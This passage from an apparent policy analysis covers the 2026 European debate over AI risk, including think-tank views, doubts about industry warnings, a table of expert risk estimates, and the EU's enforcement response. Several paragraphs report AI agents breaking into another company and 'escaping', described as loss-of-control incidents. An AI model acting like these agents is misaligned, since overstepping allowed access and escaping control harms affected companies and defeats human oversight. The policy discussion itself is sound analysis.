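The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a large Brussels think tank that works on most EU policies, was uncomfortable with the new mood. In *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), it warned that the debate over AI risk was becoming divisive. It put "catastrophic risks" in quotation marks and attributed the fear of them to one side of the debate. The fears it described ranged from AI that helps people make weapons to AI that pursues its own goals and builds its own successors.

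These fears require different policies, which is a good reason to want a strategy. Paying hospitals to fix their software helps against cyberattacks, but a government worried about self-improving AI has to find out what happens inside a few American companies. If ministers treat both as one danger, they may spend their money on whichever was in the news most recently.

Benjamin Pajot, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), was more suspicious of the people giving the warnings. In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, he describes how the summer revived "apocalyptic" prophecies and asks what strategies lie behind the industry's sudden agreement on safety. By autumn the largest companies were calling for a pause and for regulation, which would have been hard to imagine in 2023. Pajot also questions how much weight to give the dramatic resignation in September of an Anthropic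 engineer with little experience.

EUalive gave reasons for this suspicion. Warnings about danger make a rival's next launch politically harder, support limits on selling advanced chips abroad, and make a closed, paid service look responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic had urged Washington to act against free Chinese models, which undercut their prices. Virkkunen also said that talk of extinction might be part of the companies' marketing, though she added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not sell it.

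The suspicion is reasonable when a company makes predictions, but it doesn't explain the summer's disclosures well. Admitting that their agents had broken into another company was bad advertising for both developers and exposed them to fines and lawsuits. People can also profit from warning about a product they sincerely fear.

Estimates of the danger differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. EUalive compared several:

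| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| A panel of 194 experts | AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| A survey of 272 experts | More than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |

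These figures are all estimates. The last is probably the most useful to a minister, because the experts also considered what would happen if governments and companies took practical precautions. In that case, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, which still included cyberattacks and weapons. Someone who finds Hubinger's figure absurd could still conclude from this that precautions are worth paying for.

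### Whether the incidents or the field changed official language

The incidents explain the timing better than the policy work does. For most of 2025 and the first half of 2026, safety organisations were briefing officials and the code of practice listed loss of control as a risk, but European leaders talked mainly about competitiveness. After July, von der Leyen and Virkkunen spoke publicly about escaping agents and used that summer's incidents as their examples. It is very unlikely that a few more policy papers would have had the same effect.

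The Commission could respond to the incidents because the AI Act gave it enforcement powers from August, a date legislators had fixed long before the Hugging Face break-in. The duties that officials asked about, including access for outside evaluators, came from the Act and the code. People from safety organisations had helped to write the code and had pushed for the clause on outside evaluators. Without these rules, the EU would probably have treated the break-ins as ordinary cybersecurity breaches and asked the companies to cooperate.

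The field also supplied some of the vocabulary. The European Commission now treats "loss-of-control incidents" as the ordinary name for the break-ins, which officials could have called hacking or product failures. The term has practical consequences because signatories of the code must always assess the risk of loss of control.

A third influence came from staff at the big American AI companies. In July, more than a thousand of them asked the US government for ways to slow the most advanced AI development. Some belong to the same AI safety movement as the European organisations, but no group in Brussels can take credit for their request.

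Organisations in the field were at least well placed when officials became interested. Uuk reported that the September strategy on transformative AI was presented to national officials at the AI Board on 18 November by one of its authors. Human-rights groups had also gained a formal role. On 16 November, the Act's advisory forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. She had criticised the code for making it optional to assess the risk of discrimination. The forum was considering whether to work on AI agents or AI companions.

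The change in official language also has limits. In October Virkkunen said that the risks were for now mainly in cybersecurity, and that biological weapons and terrorism were more serious dangers for the future. That is close to what AISI has told British ministers for years, but well short of the field's most distinctive claim, that a sufficiently capable AI might itself become impossible to stop. Virkkunen can demand better containment without accepting that claim, and so far the companies' obligations under the AI Act don't depend on whether she accepts it.
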